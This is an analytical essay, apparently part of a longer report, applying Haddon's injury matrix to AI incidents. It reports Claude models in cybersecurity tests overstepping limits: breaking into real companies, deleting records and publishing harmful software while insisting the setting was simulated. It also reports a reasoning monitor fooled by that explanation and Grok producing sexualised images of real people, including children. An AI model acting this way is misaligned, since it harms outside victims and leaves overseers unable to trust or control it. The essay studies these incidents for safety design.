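Another analyst might start the event when Ana swallows the first extra pill, which would make the automatic check a pre-event measure. Haddon also shifted his boundaries, listing safer fuel tanks under the post-crash phase in a paper from the late 1960s and under the crash phase in his 1974 paper with Baker. The choice matters little if the analyst applies it consistently and leaves out no useful measure.

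The comparison with energy has more serious problems. Hugh DeHaven, who studied survivors of long falls, could estimate how much force a body can withstand, but there is no such threshold for a false sentence or a faked photograph. The same faked photograph might go unnoticed or ruin someone's life, depending on who sees it. The number of pictures is therefore a much poorer guide to the damage than the amount of force is in a crash.

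Haddon also proposed defining an injury as damage that shows within 48 hours. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT harmed their son over several months, without any single moment that resembles a crash. Baker and Haddon thought the three phases also worked for diseases, using polio as their example. An analyst could treat the months of conversation as one long event, but almost every possible safeguard would then fall in the "during" phase, and we would learn little from the division.

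Finally, people can look for ways round a safeguard, unlike the energy in a car crash. A barrier against misuse therefore needs repeated testing and repair as people learn how to get round it. Haddon did consider deliberate harm, and his 1973 paper includes a case study on protecting the White House from a mob.

### A misuse case: Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the parent company of the social network X, and is built into X. In July 2025 xAI released a version of its image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*.

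In late December, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results on X. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) put the rate at thousands of images per hour. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) noted that xAI's policy prohibited sexualising children.

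X responded on January 3, 2026 that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". It added that it removed such material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had neither apologised for how Grok worked nor announced any change to it. According to Ars Technica, X also promoted a reply by its owner, Elon Musk, to a user who had said that blaming Grok was like "blaming a pen". Unlike a pen, Grok can refuse a request and can publish what it produces. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reported that new terms of service, in force from January 15, made users responsible for the AI content they created.

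On January 14, X announced technical limits to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The limits also applied to paying subscribers, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported a narrower promise that Grok would not show real people undressed "where it is illegal". Lawfare quoted Musk, who blamed "adversarial hacking of Grok" and said the company fixed such bugs immediately. Vergnolle describes users getting the images with simple text prompts, though hacking may explain some of them.

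Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new limits but continued to investigate "what went wrong". It was still issuing updates in October. California's attorney general and the European Commission also began investigations. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in the first week of December 2026, though Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of its existing ones.

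The matrix below lists measures that could have reduced the harm, whether or not anyone took them. X belongs in the product column because Grok published the images there.

| Phase | User | Person in the photo | Grok and X | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Fears suspension or prosecution | Posts fewer photos | Refuse to undress real people | Laws against making such images |
| Event | Decides not to share the image | Gets an alert and objects | Check images before posting, pause the feature | Other websites block copies |
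| Post-event | Loses the account, faces prosecution | Reports the image, saves evidence | Remove images, withdraw the feature | Police, courts, counselling |

X's statement of January 3 covered four of the twelve cells. It threatened users in advance, promised to suspend them afterwards, and mentioned removing images and working with law enforcement. It left the whole event row empty, with no measures to slow the flow of images or keep them off public pages while X looked for the users responsible. It also offered nothing to the people in the photographs, before or after the event. The other two empty cells were for a safer product and better laws before the event.

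Punishing users was still worthwhile. They had asked for the images, and some people will stop if they expect to be caught. But X would have had to find and punish users about as fast as Grok could make the images. The new limits on Grok, which came eleven days after the statement, took effect without anyone having to identify a culprit. If Grok had made only 1,000 of these images an hour in that time, it would have produced 264,000. The rate must have varied, so this is only a rough estimate of how many images the delay could have allowed.

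A measure listed in the matrix is not necessarily a good idea. People could protect themselves by posting fewer photographs, but that would restrict millions who had done nothing wrong. Car clubs of the 1920s took a similar approach when they told pedestrians to keep out of the street.

### A failure case: Claude's intrusions into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In August the company found a fourth incident. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's public products, which is standard for these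 tests.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asserted that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not, and published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It deleted some of the company's records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

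An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. In July Anthropic had called this "the behavior we most want to see", in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

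No customer was involved, so the user column covers the people who ran the tests, both at Anthropic and at the outside partner that built the tests. The event begins when a model enters a system it has no permission to use.

| Phase | People running the tests | Organisations broken into | Model and test system | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Check the connection, state which systems are allowed | Strong passwords, updated software | Isolate the test, train the model to be less reckless | Safety requirements for testing partners |
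| Event | Watch long runs and stop them | Detect and shut out the intruder | Block the attack, let the model abort | Code libraries detect harmful software |
| Post-event | Search the logs, notify victims | Change passwords, restore records | Retrain the model, add new tests | An independent investigation |

A company can blame a single cell even when it blames itself. Anthropic at first described a "failure of operational security", as quoted by TechSpot, which points to the open connection. The September assessment expressed less confidence in that explanation. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their tasks.

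Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. An agent that books flights or maintains a website also needs internet access.

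Retraining helps, but not enough to rely on alone. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Each time, the newer models said they believed the environment was simulated, which was true, so these rates may not predict their behaviour in a real one. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and did not find a single root cause. Some of the other measures in the matrix would work even if the cause is unknown, as with pasteurisation.

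### How can a design limit harm that has already begun?

Haddon used an industrial machine to illustrate his matrix. A guard over the moving parts helps prevent an accident. If the machine catches a worker's hand anyway, it should shut off automatically and sound an alarm, and other people should be able to raise the alarm too. An emergency release then frees the hand.

An AI agent could have similar controls. The system would cut the connection and alert staff if the agent tried to reach an address outside its task. The agent would also have a safe way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone often had time to intervene.

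Automatic monitors can interrupt an agent faster than people can. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably. This result is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic already knew what had happened in these cases, and the next incident may look different. Another monitor, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A shut-off should therefore depend at least partly on facts that don't depend on the model's explanation, such as the address it is contacting.

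Limits on scale and speed reduce the damage when detection is slow. The number of harmful outputs is roughly the rate at which the system produces them multiplied by the time it takes someone to stop it. If an image tool makes 1,000 abusive pictures an hour and the company takes 24 hours to stop it, the tool will have made about 24,000.

| Design | Harmful images per hour | Hours until stopped | Total |
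|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 24 | 24,000 |
| Slower image-making | 200 | 24 | 4,800 |
| Automatic pause when complaints surge | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Both | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Honest users would have to put up with slower service and occasional false alarms. Troublemakers might also organise complaints to shut down a feature they disliked, so staff would need to review each pause quickly. A limit on each account is easier on honest users, but does little against someone who opens hundreds of accounts.

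Designers can make some actions reversible. An agent could move deleted records to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, or schedule a payment for the next morning so that the customer has time to cancel it. But a private photograph or stolen data cannot be recalled once somebody has copied it, so the safeguard has to come earlier. For example, the agent could need a person's approval before it publishes or sends anything sensitive. Asking for approval at every step would be a mistake, because people soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

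### What should happen afterwards?

After an incident, a company first has to find out what happened. Anthropic could do so because it had kept records of its tests, but keeping them was not enough. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, which had taken place in January. The company came across it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

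Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Claude may not be reliable at finding its own misconduct, which is one reason METR's investigation matters. Under the initial eight-week agreement, which the two sides can extend, METR can read transcripts and question employees.

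Half a century ago, injury researchers built a system for reporting injuries quickly. Baker and Haddon describe how 119 American emergency rooms recorded each day's injuries from products such as toys, stoves and lawnmowers, and a central agency collected the reports overnight by telephone line. Officials used them to warn the public and set safety standards. A similar system for AI could collect reports from companies, hospitals and schools, so that officials would not have to wait for journalists to discover incidents. The reports would not need to include whole conversations, which often contain private information.

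For victims of faked sexual images, the most urgent need is usually to get the images taken down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove one after a valid request. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A platform can also compute a digital fingerprint of a reported image and use it to block new copies, so the victim doesn't have to report each one. Someone who alters the image enough may still get it through, and websites outside the fingerprinting scheme can ignore it.

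A recall protects people who might otherwise be harmed later. X's limits on Grok worked much like a recall, and X could impose them because it still controlled the tool people were using.

Victims still need help after the hazard is removed. A person whose photograph Grok altered might need counselling, a lawyer and a record of who made the image. An organisation that a model has broken into needs to know quickly which passwords to change and which records to check. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but the victim of the January incident could not have received notice before August.

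Ana took the wrong dose for three days, and an earlier warning could have helped her. If another customer had reported the chatbot's mistake on the first day, the pharmacy could have searched its logs for everyone who got the same advice and called them that evening.

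## Does this framework improve on other ways of analysing AI incidents?

The Haddon matrix would improve on other methods if it helped analysts think of more useful safety measures, agree more often, or prevent more harm. Prevention matters most, because analysts can list many measures that don't work, or agree on the wrong one. Studies from sport, road safety and emergency medicine suggest that the matrix can reveal neglected measures, but none tested whether it improves agreement or prevention.

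### Has anyone tested the matrix?

The best evidence comes from sport. Vriend, Gouttebarge and colleagues (2017), in *Intervention Strategies Used in Sport Injury Prevention Studies*, found 155 controlled studies of ways to prevent sudden injuries such as sprains and concussions, and sorted them into a modified matrix with 20 cells. More than half tested ways to change what athletes did, mostly through training. Only 14 examined the rules of a sport, and eight examined how to prevent a second injury after the first. Yet at least three-quarters of the studies of rule changes reported a statistically significant effect, a higher share than for training programmes or protective equipment.

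The matrix therefore showed that researchers had concentrated on athletes, much as road safety campaigners had once concentrated on drivers. It did not show that rule changes work better, because few studies tested them, most of those lacked random assignment, and the reviewers did not assess their quality. Some of the gaps may be unavoidable, because not every measure suits every sport. Only one reviewer extracted the data, so the study does not measure how often two people would choose the same cell.

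Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues (2019), in *Extending classic Haddon’s matrix for road safety promotion*, used the matrix to organise 467 factors in road injuries from 57 articles. After merging duplicates, they had 76 factors, 41 of which belonged to the period before the crash. The matrix can evidently organise many factors, but organising them does not show which remedies work.

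Researchers have also applied the matrix to deliberate harm. Yan and Yu (2019), in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, gave nine experts from a Chinese military medical academy an analysis of 111 subway bombings. The experts then filled in a matrix together, including only entries that more than half of them approved. One proposal was to prepare ordinary hospitals along each subway line to treat radiation sickness, in case someone set off a bomb containing radioactive material. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* uses the matrix similarly for medical care in warfare.

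Yan and Yu concluded that the matrix made preparation more efficient, but they did not compare their panel with one that worked without it. Their experts might have thought of the same measures anyway. The experts were also planning how to treat the injured, which is a different task from stopping a bomber.

*Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* calls the matrix "a validated model". "Widely used" would be a safer description, since none of the studies above compared analysts who used it with analysts who did not.

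### Would adding layers help?

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents safeguards as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. In 2019, transport safety researchers proposed combining this model with the Haddon matrix for cars that can drive without human supervision. They divided the car into hardware and software, and its physical surroundings into roads and communication networks. With the person and the social environment, this made six layers, each with entries for before, during and after a crash. If one layer lacked a safety measure, analysts would look for another layer that could compensate.

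The researchers were particularly worried about designers' assumptions. Engineers define the conditions in which a car can drive itself safely, but a passenger might change the destination so often that they are effectively choosing the route turn by turn. The researchers wanted analysts to work through imagined crashes layer by layer, and engineers to turn the results into tests. They offered the framework for others to develop and did not compare it with existing methods.

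The proposal is useful for AI because it draws attention to how safeguards depend on one another. Suppose the pharmacy checks its chatbot's answers but misses one wrong dose in ten, and one customer in ten doesn't read the packet. If these lapses are independent, one wrong answer in 100 gets past both safeguards. But if customers stop reading the packet because they know the pharmacy checks every dose, one in ten gets past both. An ordinary matrix would list both safeguards without showing that the first had weakened the second.

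### What do other methods record?

Oil and chemical companies often use bow-tie diagrams. The middle of the diagram is the moment when someone loses control of a hazard, with lines running to it from possible causes on the left and from it to possible consequences on the right. The analyst draws each safeguard on the line it should block, so a cause with no safeguard is easy to see. For example, an AI agent might delete a company's files because it misunderstood a request, or because an attacker had hidden instructions on a web page. Asking the customer to confirm the request at the start would help with the misunderstanding but would leave the attacker's line without a safeguard.

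The engineer Nancy Leveson takes a different approach, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, accidents happen when people, rules and machines do not keep a system within safe limits, which can occur even if no part has broken. Leveson and John Thomas used this idea to develop a method for finding hazards, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

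*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. Next, they look for control actions that would be dangerous if taken, omitted or mistimed. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

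The researchers tried this on a system that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the storyboard case, developers might set a safety filter at the wrong level, possibly because the person responsible for safety requirements had too little time to review the data before launch. The researchers also found that people who build models often have no way to send feedback to the people who collected the data.

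A control diagram of Ana's case would show that the pharmacy receives customers' complaints but only the AI company can retrain the model. If no arrow runs from the pharmacy to the company, the complaints don't reach it, and the model may go on giving the wrong dose. This gap is easier to notice in a diagram than in a Haddon matrix, where an analyst could enter "pass complaints to the developer" only after thinking of it.

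STPA takes more time and expertise than filling in a table. For the storyboard case alone, Rismani interviewed eight people and ran a workshop for 15. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that a diagram of control and feedback represents collaboration poorly. Four people tried an early draft of their guide, but the researchers did not test whether people found more hazards with it than with a simpler method. Their study is therefore no better evidence of prevention than the studies of the matrix.

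*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) combines some of these ideas. It separates an agent's "cognitive errors" from factors in the system's design and in its context, such as the tools it can use. The errors come right before the incident, but the other factors lead to them. Analysts who keep this in mind are less likely to treat the last mistake as the whole cause, as officials did when they claimed that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes.

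The CSET AI Harm Framework classifies the harm itself. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so researchers can record near misses without counting them as injuries. CSET left the severity and spread of harm for later versions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and when they arise. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) applied this scheme to 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. The sources attributed 41 percent of the risks to AI systems and 39 percent to people, and described almost equal shares as intentional and unintentional. These are shares of the risks people have written about, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

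Unlike Haddon's phases, timing in this scheme means before or after deployment. The chatbot's wrong answer and Ana's hospital treatment both come after deployment, so the category does not distinguish preventing an injury from treating it. But the scheme records intent, which an analyst using the matrix could easily leave out.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 AI incidents. Under its codebook, coders also record who committed any misuse: the deployer, the user or a third party such as a fraudster. They do not judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

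| Method | What it adds | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Haddon matrix | Measures for each phase, including repair | Phone other customers who got the same answer |
| Bow-tie diagram | Which safeguard blocks which path | A dose check blocks the path from a wrong answer to an overdose |
| STPA | Who controls what, and what feedback they get | Complaints do not reach the AI company |
| CSET framework | Kind of harm, and whether it has happened | Liver damage: tangible, occurred |
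| MIT scheme | Actor, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

Analysts can use more than one framework. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that classifications of causes and of harms answer different questions, so a database can use several at once. The AI Incident Database does this, although nobody has applied any one scheme to all of its incidents. The matrix is better for thinking of remedies than the CSET and MIT schemes, which help researchers describe and count incidents. Its main advantage over STPA is that it is quicker.

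### Can a table show how an organisation fails?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to analysing AI safety one part at a time. They argue that accidents arise from interactions between people, technology and organisations, and can happen even when every part works as intended. The title adapts Nader's, replacing speed with AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of model performance.

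One of their examples is a model for choosing which American patients should get extra care. It used the cost of patients' health care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but did not realise that their choice of measure was causing it.

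Kroll and colleagues also describe six organisational problems that have preceded disasters: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over safety, constant rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators and users. For example, an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

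A matrix can include some of these problems. Yan and Yu's matrix had a column for the social environment and organisational culture, where an AI company could enter "let safety staff delay a launch". But a table does not show how the entry in one cell changes the effect of another. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, telling the models that they had no internet access would have been harmless if the test had been isolated. With the connection open, this instruction may have encouraged them to treat real companies as simulations. The matrix for that case lists isolating the test and retraining the model separately, so a reader could easily miss how the instructions and the open network interacted.

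Analysts could draw arrows between the matrix's cells, or use the matrix to collect ideas and a control diagram to see how they interact. *From monocausality to systems thinking* presents systems thinking about sports injuries as both a complement and an alternative to older methods. Using both a matrix and a diagram makes sense for a serious AI incident, if investigators have time. A control diagram would be excessive if a small business's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

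Kroll and colleagues have not shown that their approach prevents more harm either. They accept that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more research, and that nobody can assume documentation reduces risk. They also warn that safety paperwork can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals". That could easily happen to a matrix if a company fills it in after deciding to launch.

### Where does the matrix work least well?

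Some harms, like the one Adam Raine's parents allege, don't begin at a clear moment. Vriend and colleagues excluded injuries from gradual overuse because Haddon had not developed the matrix for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in the case of Sewell Setzer, who died after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The conversations as a whole could end in harm without any single message being dangerous enough to trigger a filter.

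The best reply is that analysts can divide a long process into shorter events. Injury researchers already do this with repeat offenders, for example by treating a drunk driver's rehabilitation as a post-event measure for the last crash and a pre-event measure for the next one. Each conversation with a chatbot could likewise count as an event, and the company could use the hours between conversations to alert a parent or restrict the next session. Dividing the process helps less with harms such as a gradual decline in students' writing skills, because nobody can say which conversation caused it.

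A matrix also describes the situation at one time, but people who misuse AI on purpose can adapt to safeguards. Analysts could fill in a second matrix that assumes the attacker has read the first. They could also favour measures that limit the damage however the attack happens, although these don't prevent the attack itself. A hospital near the subway can treat the injured wherever the bomber hid the bomb, and a bank can freeze a suspicious payment whether the fraudster used a fake voice or a fake email.

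Other harms could be too large for any post-event remedy, as when an AI system helps someone start a deadly pandemic. Most measures in the post-event row would then be far too weak, which would usefully show that nearly all the protection has to come earlier. But the cells of a matrix all look equally important, so analysts need to state how much harm each measure could realistically prevent.

Harms on this scale are also too great for society to learn from only after they happen. Investigators need reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only once harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, however, developers of the most advanced models must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has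 been hurt.

Finally, the matrix contains no rule about who should act or pay. This can be an advantage during an investigation, because people are more willing to admit mistakes when nobody is allocating blame. Someone must still choose between the measures afterwards, so a later version of the matrix adds a third dimension for comparing them by effectiveness, cost, freedom, fairness, stigma, public preferences and feasibility.

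This version's example is house fires started by cigarettes. Fire fighters could install smoke detectors in poor households at public expense, or the law could require cigarettes that put themselves out, which would place more of the cost on manufacturers. The third dimension makes the choice explicit, but planners have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. For AI incidents, planners could also name a developer, deployer or user to carry out each measure, and use a control diagram to check that this party can do so.

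### How could researchers test the matrix on AI incidents?

Researchers could test the matrix with a fairly small trial. They would randomly assign analysts to two groups and give everyone the same six incident reports, including a failure, a careless misuse, a deliberate fraud and a gradual harm. The analysts would have 30 minutes per incident to list measures that could have reduced the harm. One group would use the matrix, and the other would have a blank sheet and instructions to think of as many measures as possible. Both groups would need equal training, or the matrix group might do better because it had practised. The groups must be separate because analysts who have used the matrix cannot forget it.

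Experts would then judge which measures were useful without knowing which group had proposed them, so someone would first have to remove words such as "post-event" that would reveal the group. A third group could use control diagrams, to test whether the matrix is better than another structured method or only better than a blank sheet.

The number of analysts needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose analysts without the matrix find an average of eight useful measures per incident, with a standard deviation of three between analysts, and the researchers want to detect an increase of two. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 2², or about 36 people. The two groups would spend a total of 216 hours on the incidents.

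To test agreement, the researchers need a question that both groups can answer, such as who could most easily have prevented the harm (the developer, the deployer, the user or someone else). Six incidents are too few, so several analysts from each group would answer the question for a larger sample. Jiao and colleagues used 150 incidents to check their coding.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If *P*ₒ is the share of incidents on which two analysts agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ). For example, if two analysts agree on 80 percent of incidents and would be expected to agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa is 0.67.

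Earlier studies suggest that agreement between analysts will vary by category. On a similar scale, Jiao and colleagues reported agreement of 0.73 for the type of harm but only 0.67 for the type of failure, partly because coders found it hard to separate improper use from malicious use. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, two people had an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.17 for one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest. The trial should therefore report agreement for each category, because a good average can hide one that analysts cannot apply consistently.

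In the same study, a language model's answers matched each person's more closely than the two people's answers matched each other. Using a model as a coder would make the trial cheaper, but its answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

Prevention is the hardest outcome to test, but copying software is much cheaper than building cars. Researchers could give each group an identical copy of a test chatbot and the same budget to add the group's three best measures. Testers would send every copy the same questions and count the harmful answers. Other testers would spend a week trying to defeat the safeguards, since some that work on the first day will fail by the fifth. The experiment could show whether the matrix group's chatbot was safer, not just whether the group had listed more ideas, but it could not assess measures such as counselling or new laws.
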